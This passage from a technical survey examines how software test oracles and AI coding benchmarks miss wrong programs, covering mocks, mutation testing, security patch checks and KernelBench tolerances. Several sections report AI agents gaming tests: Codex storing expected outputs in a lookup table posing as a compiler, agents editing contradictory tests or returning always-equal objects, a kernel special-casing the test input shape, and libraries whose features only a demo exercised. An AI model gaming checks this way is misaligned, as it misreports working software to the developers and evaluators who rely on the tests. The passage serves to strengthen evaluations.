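Schuler and Zeller's checked coverage, which Hill summarises, is stricter than ordinary coverage because it counts a statement only if it influences a value that an oracle checks. A tool can calculate this by tracing the run backwards from each assertion through everything the checked value depended on. In the list example, the statement that adds one to the change count is covered but not checked, because the size of the list doesn't depend on it. In the test of name encodings, no statement is checked.

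Schuler and Zeller gave the example of a parser, a program that turns text into structured data. Its tests ran 83% of its statements but checked none of the parsed results. Schuler and Zeller also warned that a program without any oracles can get a high mutation score, because some mutants crash and a crash counts as a failed test. The `load` method in jsoup had a perfect score for that reason.

Checked coverage is better at finding missing assertions than weak ones. The `write` method that copies to two streams influences both sides of its assertion, so its statements count as checked, even though the test still passes when the method is emptied. Canedo makes the same objection about expected values that come from the code under test. The faulty function then produces both the expected and the actual value, and checked coverage counts it as fully checked.

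### Security patches that stop the crash

Like GenProg's patches, security patches written by AI agents can pass by disabling functionality. Reports of a security bug often include a proof of concept, an input that triggers the bug and typically crashes the program. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) reports that the benchmarks SEC-bench, ARVO and ExtractFix judge a patch solely by whether that input still sets off an error report. A patch that removes the whole feature containing the bug could therefore pass.

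Scores on such tests are now close to the maximum. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex, using GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3% of SEC-bench's 300 tasks. The paper warns that the agent may have memorised the developers' published patches, and that a passing patch may only suppress the crash or may break something else.

Le and colleagues at Northwestern University measured how often a patch that stops a crash also properly repairs the bug. They collected 112 historical bugs from 84 projects in C, C++, Go and Rust. For each bug, the maintainers had added or revised tests along with their own fix. An agent had to write a patch without seeing the fix or those tests. The researchers then built the patched program and ran the crashing input ten times, followed by the project's existing tests and finally the tests the maintainers had added or revised.

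Their example of the difference is a bug in PHP's `range()` function, which makes a list of values between two limits. The call `range(9.9, [])` crashed the interpreter because the code treated the empty array as text. The maintainers corrected the faulty condition. A more defensive patch raises an error whenever either limit is not text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. But `range(9.9, '0')` is a legitimate call, and PHP should read `'0'` as a number and return a list. The defensive patch rejects it, and only the maintainers' new test reveals this.

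The same agent software gave these results with three models from Anthropic:

| Model | Crash stopped | Existing tests passed | Maintainers' new tests passed | Crash-stopping patches that failed the new tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 38 of 87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 41 of 95 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 33 of 101 |

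In Le and colleagues' study, nearly every patch passed the existing tests, including many that had not stopped the crash, so passing them was almost no evidence that a patch worked. The maintainers' tests were much more informative. With Opus 4.7, about a third of the patches that stopped the crash failed them. Some of these may be counterfeit patches, which hide the symptom of a defect without repairing it. Others, like the defensive patch for PHP, block the bad input but also stop a valid input from working.

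Some may also be acceptable repairs, because a maintainer's test can require one behaviour where another would have done. Le and colleagues concede that some of the tests may be too narrow, so they treat the pass rate as a lower bound on the quality of the patches. Their bugs come from projects that build within half an hour and whose maintainers write tests for their fixes, so the percentages may not apply to other software. Each model's figures come from a single run, so small differences between models are unreliable.

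Le and colleagues kept a bug only if the maintainers' own patch passed every check, which is a positive control for the tests. The agents' failures are close to a negative control. Across all the experiments, the program still crashed but passed the maintainers' new tests in only one of 734 results.

Le and colleagues also tried showing the agent the proof of concept, using Sonnet 4.0 on the 62 Go bugs. For these bugs, the proof of concept is a short, readable program that calls the vulnerable function. The number of patches that stopped the crash rose from 43 to 59, and the number that passed the maintainers' tests rose from 26 to 30.

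## Can the tests tell working software from hardcoded answers and mocked calls?

A program can also pass tests with something simpler in place of the missing logic, such as the answer a test expects, or a constant where it should call another service. Testers make similar substitutions on purpose with mocks. A mock replaces a component the program depends on, such as a database or web service, and returns values the tester chose. If the tester chooses those values badly, the test can't distinguish a program that uses the component properly from one that ignores it.

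### A currency service and five wrong versions

The following example is constructed. A company bills foreign customers in their own currencies and keeps its accounts in dollars. For each invoice, a service fetches the exchange rate, converts the amount and posts the result to the company's ledger:

```python
def bill(invoice, rates, ledger):
    rate = rates.get(invoice.currency)
    total = round(invoice.amount * rate, 2)
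    ledger.post(invoice.number, total)
    return "posted"
```

The rate is the number of dollars per unit of the foreign currency. If the ledger refuses a record, `ledger.post` raises an error, and so does `bill`. Five wrong versions each change one thing:

| Wrong version | Change |
|---|---|
| 1. Conversion deleted | `total = invoice.amount` |
| 2. Answer hardcoded | `total = 100` |
| 3. Rate hardcoded | `rate = 1.25`, with no call to the rate service |
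| 4. Errors swallowed | ignores any error from `ledger.post` and returns `"posted"` |
| 5. Only euros handled | `rate = rates.get("EUR")`, whatever the invoice's currency |

Suite 1 mocks the rate service to always return 1.0 and the ledger to accept everything. It bills 80 euros and checks that the mock ledger received 80. Suite 2 is the same except that the mocked rate is 1.25, so the ledger should receive 100.

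Suite 3 starts a test server that acts as both the rate service and the ledger. The program connects to it over the network, with no mocks inside the program. The server draws three different rates at random, for euros, pounds and Swiss francs. The suite bills 80 in each currency, then reads the records that arrived at the server and compares each with 80 times the rate drawn. It then makes the ledger refuse a fourth invoice and checks that `bill` raises an error.

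| Program | Suite 1 | Suite 2 | Suite 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct version | accept | accept | accept |
| 1. Conversion deleted | **accept** | reject | reject |
| 2. Answer hardcoded | reject | **accept** | reject |
| 3. Rate hardcoded | reject | **accept** | reject |
| 4. Errors swallowed | **accept** | **accept** | reject |
| 5. Only euros handled | **accept** | **accept** | reject |
| Wrong versions rejected | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

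Suite 1 still passes when the conversion is deleted because multiplying by 1.0 changes nothing. Extreme mutation would not reveal this, because it empties the whole of `bill`, which leaves the ledger without a record and makes the suite fail.

Suite 1's score is also too high. The suite rejects versions 2 and 3 only because their constants came from suite 2. Someone faking an answer for suite 1 would have written `total = 80` or `rate = 1.0`, and both would pass. That would lower the suite's score to 0 of 5. A control that fakes an answer therefore has to use the inputs of the suite it is meant to test.

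Running suites 1 and 2 together would reject the first three versions. But a program that stored both answers, 80 for a rate of 1.0 and 100 for a rate of 1.25, would pass both suites without doing any arithmetic.

In suite 3, the three currencies have different rates, so no single rate or total can be right for all of them. Three fixed rates would be enough to reject these five versions. The random draw is meant to catch a program that has stored the whole set. If the server picks three different values from the 151 between 0.50 and 2.00 in steps of 0.01, a stored set has a 1 in 151 × 150 × 149 chance of matching, or about 1 in 3.4 million.

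Randomness doesn't help catch version 4, which behaves correctly unless the ledger refuses a record, so only the refused invoice exposes it. Suite 3 can still miss faults outside this corpus. For example, if it looks up each record by invoice number and checks the amount, it will accept a program that posts every invoice twice.

### A compiler that was a lookup table

AI agents have written programs much like versions 2 and 5. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, a preprint from the company Weco AI, gave coding agents 30 tasks that ranged from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. Each task has a written specification and two test suites. The agent can run the visible suite as often as it likes, and never sees the held-out suite. The visible tests mostly check one feature at a time, while the held-out tests combine the same features. A reference implementation passes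 both. The measure of interest is the gap between the two pass rates:

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}}$$

One task asks for a C compiler. In one run, OpenAI's agent Codex put the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the resulting outputs in a table. Its 2,900-line "compiler" looked up the source code it was given and produced a program that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

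Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure around the agent favours versions with high scores on the visible tests, and selected the lookup table over the real compiler.

Zhao and colleagues found few deliberate tricks of this kind. More often, an agent built features that worked separately and failed together. One database written for the benchmark passed every visible test and 35% of the held-out ones. It could join two tables, and it could group the rows of one table, but its grouping code could not find the columns that a join had brought in. (The held-out suite for that task has only 11 tests, so the percentage is rough.)

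Large programs had the worst gaps. The largest gap was 21 percentage points for reference implementations with fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points for those with more than 25,000. Size explains only a small part of the variation, though (*R*² = 0.21).

The gap measures how far the visible tests overstate a program's quality, whatever the reason. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", a term for gaming a measure instead of doing the task, which seems too broad. They say that the agent didn't game the database task deliberately, and a held-out test that combines features may simply be harder to pass. When they added tests of combined features to the visible suites, the database's gap fell from 35 points to 9, but the C compiler's rose by 25.

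Human supervision doesn't necessarily prevent the problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program, under continuous supervision. The compiler passes all of the more than 900 C programs in the GCC torture suite, a standard collection its developers tested it against. On SpecBench it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out tests.

Nearly all of the difference came from invalid programs. For example, Claude's C Compiler accepted a `break` statement outside any loop or `switch`, which C forbids, along with function calls with too many arguments and variables declared twice. The torture suite checks that valid programs run correctly, but not that the compiler rejects invalid ones. Version 5 of the currency service has the same kind of fault, since it works only for the one kind of input in the tests.

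### A perfect score with the library disconnected

The lookup table failed as soon as the inputs changed. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) describes software that behaved correctly on almost every test, although the requested component often contributed nothing to that behavior.

The three Microsoft researchers gave agents a working data table for web pages and asked for the same table in Angular, a different web framework. It had to be a reusable library that other developers could build into their own pages. Such a library shows nothing on screen by itself, so the agent was also supposed to build a demo page on top of it. The 222 tests operated that page in a browser.

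The researchers ran GitHub's Copilot agent 18 times, nine with Claude Opus 4.7 and nine with GPT-5.5. In 12 of the runs, the agent could run the tests while it worked and see by name which ones passed, but could not read their code. The researchers then checked row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation in each library.

| Could the agent run the tests? | Runs | Scores out of 222 | Runs with a dead or missing feature in the library |
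|---|---|---|---|
| No | 6 | 148 to 189 | 0 |
| Yes | 12 | 221 or 222 in eleven runs, 161 in one | 7 |

A feature counted as dead if the library had code for it but the demo used a separate copy, and as missing if only the demo had it. In both cases the tests passed, but a developer who installed the library would not get the tested feature. One GPT-5.5 run scored 221 with no library and the entire table in a single 1,758-line file. The run that scored 161 was the only one of the 12 in which the agent never ran the suite.

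To confirm that the features were dead, Ma and colleagues took a GPT-5.5 run that had scored 222 and replaced the library's resizing code with code that does nothing. All 29 resizing tests still passed. The same change broke 12 of the 29 tests in a Claude run that had also scored 222, which shows that removing the code does break tests when the demo depends on the library.

Ma and colleagues do not call this cheating. A correct library would pass all 222 tests, and no test rewards wrong behaviour. Their results come from one task and two agent configurations, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

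The suite's weakness was that it depended on a demo written by the agent. An evaluator who supplied the demo would be testing the library itself. Ma and colleagues had to do this for the six runs without tests, in which the agents delivered libraries but no demos. They wrote an adapter by hand for each run because every agent had designed its own interface.

### Mocks that run and mocks that check

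*Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 1.2 million code changes on GitHub, which found that coding agents add mocks more often than human developers do. The paper itself examines whether such mocks are any good.

A test with mocks has up to three kinds of mock code. The mock object replaces the real component. Stubs set its responses, such as a return value or an error. Mock assertions check how the program used the mock object, for instance how many times the program called it and with what arguments.

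A payment example in the study shows how a mock assertion can catch a fault that a test of the result misses. A service may try to charge a card up to three times, but should try again only if the bank's system times out. In the test, the mock bank times out on the first call and approves the second. A faulty version calls the bank a third time after the approval. The correct and faulty versions both report a successful payment, so a test of the result accepts both. A mock assertion that requires exactly two calls rejects the faulty one. A similar assertion would catch the program that posts each invoice twice, which suite 3 might accept.

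Ning and colleagues collected 165 test suites from Java and Python projects, refined or wrote the mock code in them, and then removed it. Six language models and three coding agents had to write it again. The first measure was whether the tests passed. The second was how closely the new mock code matched the reference, as an F1 score, which reaches 100% only if the new code contains everything in the reference and nothing else. These are the averages:

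| | Java, models alone | Java, agents | Python, models alone | Python, agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases that pass | 56% | 81% | 87% | 86% |
| Match with reference stubs | 62% | 69% | 68% | 49% |
| Match with reference mock assertions | 62% | 62% | 72% | 45% |

In Java, the agents produced far more passing tests than the models did, but their mock assertions were no closer to the reference. In Python, the agents' mocks passed about as often as the models' but matched the reference much less well. One likely reason is that an agent can run the tests and keep editing until they pass. The experiment saved an agent's work only after every test passed, and a test can pass even if its mock returns the wrong response.

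A mock that differs from the reference can be just as good, so Ning and colleagues also used negative controls. They made mutants of the code under test that repeated a call, dropped one, changed an argument, added a forbidden call or swapped the order of two calls. They kept only mutants that passed the ordinary assertions but failed a mock assertion in the reference suite. They then measured the share of these mutants that the new tests rejected, and the agents did no better than the models alone.

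Agents can also weaken ordinary assertions. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) examined agents that wrote Rust test suites, some translated from C++. It found evidence in 75 runs (11.1%) that the finished suite kept an assertion that either preserved an error in the implementation or no longer checked the intended behaviour. A suite can pass because of such an assertion.

### Bad candidates that ship with the benchmark

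A benchmark developer can look for these weaknesses before testing any model. *Good Tech, Messy Spec* (Veit, 2026), a paper from Ashiba Research, presents 17 cybersecurity tasks, each with a wrong solution. The agent receives a program with a security bug, some visible tests, and project documents such as security policies and incident reports. Hidden tests check requirements that are in the documents but not covered by the visible tests.

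The wrong solution, which Veit calls the bad candidate, is the fix that a competent programmer might write without taking in the documents. He ran it alongside two other versions of each program and required this pattern of results:

| Version | Visible tests | Hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, with the original bug | fail | fail |
| Bad candidate | pass | fail |
| Good candidate | pass | pass |

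All 51 versions produced the required results. The baseline is a null submission, and the good candidate is a positive control. The bad candidate shows that the visible tests alone would accept a wrong fix and that the hidden tests reject it.

In one task, a search in a project-management service with many customers returns other customers' projects. The bad candidate stops the leak, but it returns "Forbidden" when someone requests another customer's project, which reveals that the project exists. The design document requires "Not found". The bad candidate also lets any user change a project's billing code, which the documents reserve for administrators.

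Veit ran Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, two models from 2025, four times each on this task. All eight fixes passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones. Unlike the bad candidate, they used the right error messages and failed only the check on who may change what.

This difference exposes a weakness in the validation. The task has three hidden checks, and the bad candidate fails all of them. If the permissions check had been faulty and always passed, the other two would still have rejected the bad candidate, the table would have looked the same, and all eight of the models' fixes would have received full marks. Using a separate bad candidate for each check, with only the fault that check should catch, would rule this out.

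One author created the 17 tasks and wrote the bad candidates by hand, and most of the model results come from two to four runs each, so those results are rough. The validation doesn't depend on them, and anyone can repeat it with the published files.

### Tests that correct software must fail

*ImpossibleBench*, an anonymous submission to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, reverses the usual design by keeping a programming task's specification and changing the tests to contradict it. In one task, a function must count certain whole numbers in a range. The correct count for one test is 2, but the altered test requires 3.

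A correct program fails this test. The instructions tell the agent to follow the specification, leave the tests alone and report any conflict, so an agent that passes has presumably fitted its program to the test, and the benchmark counts every pass as cheating. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised the test's input or returned an object that compared as equal to anything.

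As a control, the developers ran each altered test for the SWE-bench tasks on the original correct patch and on an empty patch, and discarded the test if either patch passed. This removed 8.8% of the tests with one changed value and 3.4% of those with an added contradiction. The developers could not check the tests for the other tasks this way because those tasks came from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles without standard solutions.

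Counting every pass as cheating may slightly overstate the amount of cheating. One published example requires an error message to match both the name of a missing attribute and the name of the property that tried to read it. A single message could mention both names and arguably still meet the specification. The developers also report that when they hid the tests, the few solutions that passed were mostly general enough to accommodate unexpected tests.

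*ImpossibleBench* measures how readily an agent exploits tests, while negative controls measure how many wrong programs an oracle accepts. Suppose 10% of an agent's submissions on an ordinary benchmark are fitted to the tests, and the oracle accepts 40% of those. Then 4% of all submissions earn credit they don't deserve. *ImpossibleBench*'s figures relate to the 10% but can't simply be substituted for it, because an agent can also pass an ordinary task by solving it.

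Cheating rates also depend heavily on the benchmark and the instructions. GPT-5, released in 2025, cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed value, but on only 2.9% of the corresponding LiveCodeBench tasks. On LiveCodeBench tasks with an added contradiction, stricter instructions cut its rate from 92% to 1%. These figures are for older models and are weak evidence about current ones.

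### Keeping the mocks and testing the boundary

Mocks are still worth using. Tests with mocks run quickly and give the same result every time because they don't depend on a network or an outside server. When such a test fails, the fault is probably in the code under test. A mock can also produce a timeout on demand, as in the payment example, which a real bank won't do. Ning and colleagues cite a study in which 83% of the test cases with mocks were for components that were unavailable, unreliable or hard to set up.

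It makes sense to keep these tests and add a smaller number that use the real connection between the program and the outside service. After every edit, developers of the currency service could run mocked tests that use a rate other than 1.0, and before each release they could run suite 3. The mocked tests would locate most faults quickly, and suite 3 would catch a program that never calls the rate service or hides a failed posting.

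But Suite 3's server is itself a stand-in, and its author may have misunderstood the real service. Suppose the real service quotes euros per dollar, while the test server quotes dollars per euro. When the test server returns 1.25, the program multiplies 80 euros by that rate, gets the correct 100 dollars, and passes. For the same exchange rate, the real service would return 0.80, and the program would post 64 dollars.

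Contract tests can catch some disagreements of this kind. *Rebuild Dossier* (Fawcett, 2026) explains that a tool called Pact records the requests a program makes to a mock server and the responses it expects. The provider of the real service then checks its software against that record. Another tool, Schemathesis, generates requests from the written description of a service and checks the live service's responses against that description. The contract would catch the inverted rate only if it specified which way round the service quotes the rate, because 0.80 and 1.25 are both valid numbers.

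Recording tools such as VCR and WireMock capture a running service's responses and replay them in later tests. The recorded values are realistic but fixed, so a program can hardcode them as easily as the 100 in suite 2.

A contract test can't replace suite 3 either. Version 1 of the currency service requests the right rate and receives it in the right format, so its requests would satisfy the contract, but it never uses the rate. To catch this, a test has to check the amount written to the ledger.

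## How are wrong programs generated in bulk, and how is each shown to be wrong?

Veit wrote 17 wrong fixes by hand, but estimating what share of faults an oracle misses requires thousands of wrong programs. Mutation testing can supply that many, although someone still has to show that each mutant is wrong rather than equivalent to the original.

In the preprint *Measuring the Checker*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) generated wrong programs in bulk for KernelBench, a benchmark of how well language models write fast code for graphics processors, and showed that each program was wrong. They call the corpus KernelBench-M.

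### Comparing numbers within a tolerance

A GPU kernel is a low-level program that runs a calculation in parallel on a graphics processor. Neural networks do most of their computing in kernels, so faster kernels save time and energy. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo et al., 2025) contains 250 tasks in which a model must write a faster replacement for code written with PyTorch, a machine-learning library. KernelBench runs the replacement and the original code, which is the reference solution, on five random inputs and compares their outputs number by number.

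The outputs don't have to be identical, because computers round numbers and two correct programs may round differently. In the version that Du and colleagues tested, a kernel's output *k* passes against the reference's output *r* if

$$|k - r| \le 0.01 + 0.01\,|r|.$$

If *r* is 50, the kernel may be off by 0.51. If *r* is 0.001, it may be off by just over 0.01, which is ten times the correct answer.

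One of the tasks is softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(x)_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

The list has 393,216 numbers, so the average output is 1/393,216, or about 0.0000025. The inputs lie between 0 and 1, so no output can exceed *e*/393,216, or about 0.000007, and a kernel that returns only zeros is never off by more than that. The check allows an error of 0.01, about 4,000 times the average output, so this null submission passes every time.

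The check can overlook larger relative errors as the list gets longer. Du and colleagues calculate that the largest error it can miss is 39% of the correct value for a softmax over 64 numbers, and about 2,500 times the correct value for one over 393,216 numbers. A related task, log-softmax, takes the logarithm of each fraction. The logarithm of 0.0000025 is about −13, so a kernel that returns zeros is off by about 13 and fails.

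Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) report in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* that KernelBench has since tightened its tolerance for 32-bit numbers to 0.0001 but still allows 0.01 for 16-bit numbers. They tested all-zero outputs on 60 single-operation tasks. The zeros passed four tasks with the 16-bit tolerance and two with the 32-bit tolerance, including softmax both times.

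Agarwal and colleagues also found two wrong softmax kernels that language models had written and the check had accepted. One cut each list into pieces of 1,024 numbers and applied softmax to each piece, so its outputs added up to 384 instead of 1. It seemed to run 1.7 times as fast as the baseline, and for two days they thought it was their best result. The other filled in only 0.3% of its output. They investigated it because its apparent 283-fold speedup was physically impossible. Either checking that the outputs add up to 1 or measuring errors relative to the size of the output would have caught both kernels.

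### Making the mutants

The PyTorch references rely on closed libraries whose source code is not available to edit. Du and colleagues therefore had a language model write a plain implementation of each of 188 problems in CUDA, a language for programming Nvidia's GPUs. An automated check accepted an implementation only if it matched the reference on every set of test inputs. They mutated the accepted implementations but still used KernelBench's own reference to judge correctness.

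They then applied 124 rules. Each rule looks for a pattern in the source code and rewrites it, making one mutant for every place where the pattern occurs. Take the inner loop of a matrix multiplication:

```c
for (int k = 0; k < K; ++k) {
    sum += A[row * K + k] * B[k * N + col];
}
```

One rule starts the loop at 1, which leaves out the first term of the sum, and another stops it one step early. A third divides the two values instead of multiplying them. A fourth replaces `row * K` with `row * N`, which makes the program read the wrong part of A unless K and N are equal. When they are equal, the mutant is equivalent to the original for inputs of that shape.

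The rules produced 10,303 mutants, and Du and colleagues reduced them in three steps:

1. The compiler rejected 1,594, leaving 8,709.
2. A comparison of the compiled code removed 279 duplicates of other mutants and 177 that were equivalent to the original, leaving 8,253.
3. They searched for a witness for each remaining mutant, that is, a valid input on which it fails KernelBench's comparison. They found one for 7,384 mutants and set the other 869 aside.

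Compiling a mutant takes about 200 seconds with the standard tools, so compiling the full set on one machine would have taken 24 days. A faster compiler took 84 milliseconds per mutant, or about 14 minutes in all.

Some of the preprint's numbers are inconsistent. It gives 188 problems in one place and 189 in another, its released rule files contain 120 rules instead of 124, and its totals by fault type add up to 22 fewer than 7,384. These discrepancies are too small to affect the main results.

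### Why only mutants with witnesses count

Comparing compiled code catches only the simplest equivalent mutants. For example, a GPU splits a job into blocks that run independently, so a mutant that renumbers those blocks throughout the program compiles to different code but does the same work. Ouyang and colleagues point out that no procedure can decide in general whether two programs always behave the same.

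A witness avoids the general problem, because one failing input proves that a mutant is not equivalent. Without a witness, a mutant may or may not be equivalent, so the 869 mutants that Du and colleagues set aside include an unknown number of harmless ones and perhaps some real faults that no comparison of outputs could detect.

KernelBench's five random inputs missed 1,248 of the 7,384 mutants with witnesses, or 16.9%. They missed all 869 of the others too. If *n* of those 869 are really wrong, the miss rate is

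$$\frac{1248 + n}{7384 + n},$$

which rises from 16.9% when *n* is 0 to 25.7% when *n* is 869. Putting every survivor in the denominator would amount to assuming the higher figure, and would penalise the check for accepting programs that may be correct.

The miss rate also depends on how thorough the search for witnesses is. Late in the project, a language model wrote extra inputs aimed at the mutants that had survived everything else, and these supplied witnesses for 431 of them. Without them, the miss rate would have been 817 of 6,953, or about 12%, even though KernelBench's check would have been just as weak.

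### Checking the inputs

When a mutant fails on an input, that is evidence against the mutant only if a correct program passes on the same input. Extreme inputs can make correct GPU kernels fail.

The reason is rounding. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 leaves it unchanged. Suppose a kernel has to add 100,000,000, 1 and −100,000,000. If it adds them in that order, it gets 0. If it adds the two large numbers first, it gets 1. Kernels may add in any order, but the difference of 1 is far outside the tolerance of about 0.02, so a correct kernel can fail the check. If all three numbers are positive, both orders give 200,000,000, and the tolerance is about 2 million. Large inputs are therefore risky when their signs are mixed and fairly safe when they all have the same sign.

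Du and colleagues found that in a sum of 4,096 terms with mixed signs, multiplying the inputs by 300 was enough to make a correct kernel fail. They therefore discarded any input on which the known correct implementation failed. This validity gate is a positive control for the inputs. About 6% of the input sets that the language model wrote to find witnesses failed the gate, all because their numbers were too extreme.

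Two of KernelBench's 50 full neural networks could not pass the gate because the reference's ordinary 32-bit output fails the comparison with its own 64-bit output. A failure on them therefore doesn't show that a kernel is wrong. Du and colleagues built a second corpus from the other 48 networks. In that corpus, the official inputs failed to expose 17.3% of 8,519 witnessed faults, though the search for witnesses was less thorough.

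### What KernelBench's check missed

The overall rate of 16.9% hides large differences between kinds of fault:

| Kind of fault | Example | Mutants with a witness | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | divides instead of multiplying | 3,349 | 8.7% |
| Indexing | reads from the wrong row | 749 | 14.4% |
| Semantic | picks the last of several equal maximums instead of the first | 858 | 14.9% |
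| Boundary | skips the last element | 1,735 | 22.9% |
| Synchronisation | doesn't wait for other threads to finish | 400 | 27.8% |
| Precision | stores a result in half precision | 271 | 78.6% |

Random inputs reveal most arithmetic faults because almost any input gives a visibly wrong result. Boundary faults often affect only the part of the input left over after it is divided into blocks, and KernelBench's inputs tend to divide evenly. Synchronisation faults show up only if one thread reads a value before another has written it, which seldom happens in small, regular jobs.

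Most of the precision figure comes from a single rule, which rounds each result to half precision before storing it. The check missed 169 of the 183 mutants this rule produced. Half precision keeps about three significant digits, so the rounding error is around 0.05%, well within a tolerance of 1%. The check missed about half of the mutants from the other precision rules combined. Some programmers would call half precision a reasonable way to gain speed, although a task that specifies 32-bit numbers doesn't allow it.

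The overall miss rate is an average weighted by how often each pattern occurs in the code, and arithmetic signs are very common. If each of the six kinds counted equally, the rate would be about 28%. Du and colleagues resampled the problems and found the 16.9% overall rate stable, which suggests that it doesn't depend on a few unusual problems. The official inputs miss less than 10% of the witnessed faults in half the problems, and 40–73% in the worst. But resampling problems doesn't test the choice of rules, and different rules would give a different percentage. Du and colleagues derived some of the rules by studying mutants that had survived, and the notes on several rules explain why the official inputs don't expose the fault. Resampling also doesn't test whether these mutants resemble programmers' real mistakes.

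The corpus is better suited to comparing checks and proving that specific faults go undetected. *Measuring the Checker* claims no more than this, and says that passing its tests does not certify a kernel as correct.

Another approach labels model-written kernels with a stricter check. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) reports that KernelBench's original check accepted 93.7% of 2,638 such kernels, and that 1,487 of the accepted kernels failed the paper's own verifier. For 958 of these, the failure did not depend on any tolerance. The other 529 may only show that the two checks allow different amounts of error. A witness settles such cases more clearly because it records the input and outputs, which lets anyone check the size of the error.

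### Why more random inputs do not help

Ouyang and colleagues chose to test with five inputs after an experiment with 100 generated kernels. Fifty kernels gave the right output on all 100 random inputs, and 19 gave wrong values on every one. The other 31 failed to compile, crashed or returned output of the wrong shape. In every case, testing on the first five inputs gave the same result as testing on all 100.

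The experiment shows that five inputs are about as good as 100 from the same generator, but not that the generator produces the right kind of input. In the version that Du and colleagues tested, every input number is between 0 and 1. ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, does nothing to those inputs, so a kernel that leaves it out passes however many are drawn. A well-written softmax kernel subtracts the largest input from every input before taking exponentials, because *e*ˣ is too large for a 32-bit number once *x* passes about 88. A kernel without that safeguard also passes every time, because the test inputs are all below 1.

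*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a ReLU kernel written by GPT-5.5 that checks whether the input has the shape used in the test and, if so, returns it unchanged. The kernel passed, with a reported 374-fold speedup.

Some tasks leave almost nothing to test. Zhu and colleagues, who ran the idle agent on tau-bench, found that KernelBench included functions such as ReLU(*x* − 2), which is zero for every *x* between 0 and 1, so a kernel that always returns zero is correct on that range. They also had a language model look for flaws in generated kernels and write tests to expose them, then checked the tests by hand. They concluded that KernelBench overestimated the share of correct kernels by 31%.

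### Choosing two inputs instead of drawing five

To choose better inputs, Du and colleagues recorded which inputs reject which mutants. They then looked for a small group of inputs that together reject as many mutants as possible, which is a set cover problem. They used a greedy method, which first picks the input that rejects the most mutants, then repeatedly picks the one that rejects the most of those left.

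For example, suppose there are ten mutants, and every random input rejects the same eight. Five random inputs still reject only eight. Now suppose an input with negative numbers rejects only six mutants, including the two that the random inputs miss. That input and one random input together reject all ten.

| Inputs per problem | All witnessed mutants | Held-out mutants |
|---|---|---|
| 5 random | 83.1% | 82.9% |
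| 1 chosen | 87.1% | 84.5% |
| 2 chosen | 98.0% | 94.8% |
| 3 chosen | 99.5% | 96.4% |
| 5 chosen | 100.0% | 96.6% |

For the held-out column, Du and colleagues split each problem's mutants in half, chose inputs using one half and scored those inputs on the other. This is fairer than scoring inputs on the mutants used to choose them, because each mutant is counted only if some input rejected it, so choosing enough of those inputs would always reach 100%. But the held-out mutants came from the same rules and programs, so 94.8% may be too optimistic for faults that the rules can't produce.

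The best pair was usually one ordinary random input and one aimed at a particular weakness. Random inputs remain useful because 90 mutants failed only on them. A targeted input may be mostly zeros, so a program that reads from the wrong place in it will often read another zero, which can hide the error.

Du and colleagues also tested how much information a language model needs to write good targeted inputs, using 1,154 mutants that had survived the official inputs. Random fuzzing, which tries inputs of widely varying size, rejected 21.6% of them. When the model was told only that tests may miss subtle bugs, its inputs rejected 42.9%. When it was given a description of the kinds of fault and the safe range of input sizes, they rejected 61.0%, though it also had more attempts. Showing it the code of ten actual mutants gave a lower rate, 57.3%, apparently because it concentrated on those ten.

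They then used the corpus to assess two proposed improvements to KernelBench. The first, by Zhang and colleagues, keeps the original inputs, adds copies multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1, and lowers the tolerance to 0.001. Together these changes caught 8.5 percentage points more of the witnessed mutants, 4.0 from the inputs and 4.5 from the tolerance. Multiplying the inputs does not change their shape, so it cannot expose code that fails only when the input doesn't divide evenly into blocks.

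Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept the shapes fixed because they regard writing a kernel for one shape as a legitimate way to make it faster. If a task requires only that shape, failing on an input of another shape doesn't show that a kernel is wrong. Ouyang and colleagues describe each task as specifying the exact inputs that the kernel must handle, which supports the view that other shapes are not required. The validity gate can't settle whether a task requires other shapes, because a correct implementation may handle them even when it doesn't have to.

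The second proposal, a fuzzer from *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026), draws inputs whose sizes range over six orders of magnitude. Its code was not public, so Du and colleagues reconstructed it from the description. The reconstruction caught 86.2% of the witnessed mutants in the combined corpus, but it also rejected correct kernels 107 times because it had no validity gate.

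Those rejections may not reflect how the original tool behaves. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* reports that its fuzzer caught all 9 faulty kernels in a small corpus and passed all 15 correct ones. That fuzzer compared outputs with a 64-bit reference and set a separate tolerance for each operation, whereas Du and colleagues scored their reconstruction with KernelBench's comparison. They had made a similar mistake in an early audit of Zhang and colleagues' method, where correct kernels failed because of an input range that Du's team had guessed wrong.

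### Wrong answers written by a language model

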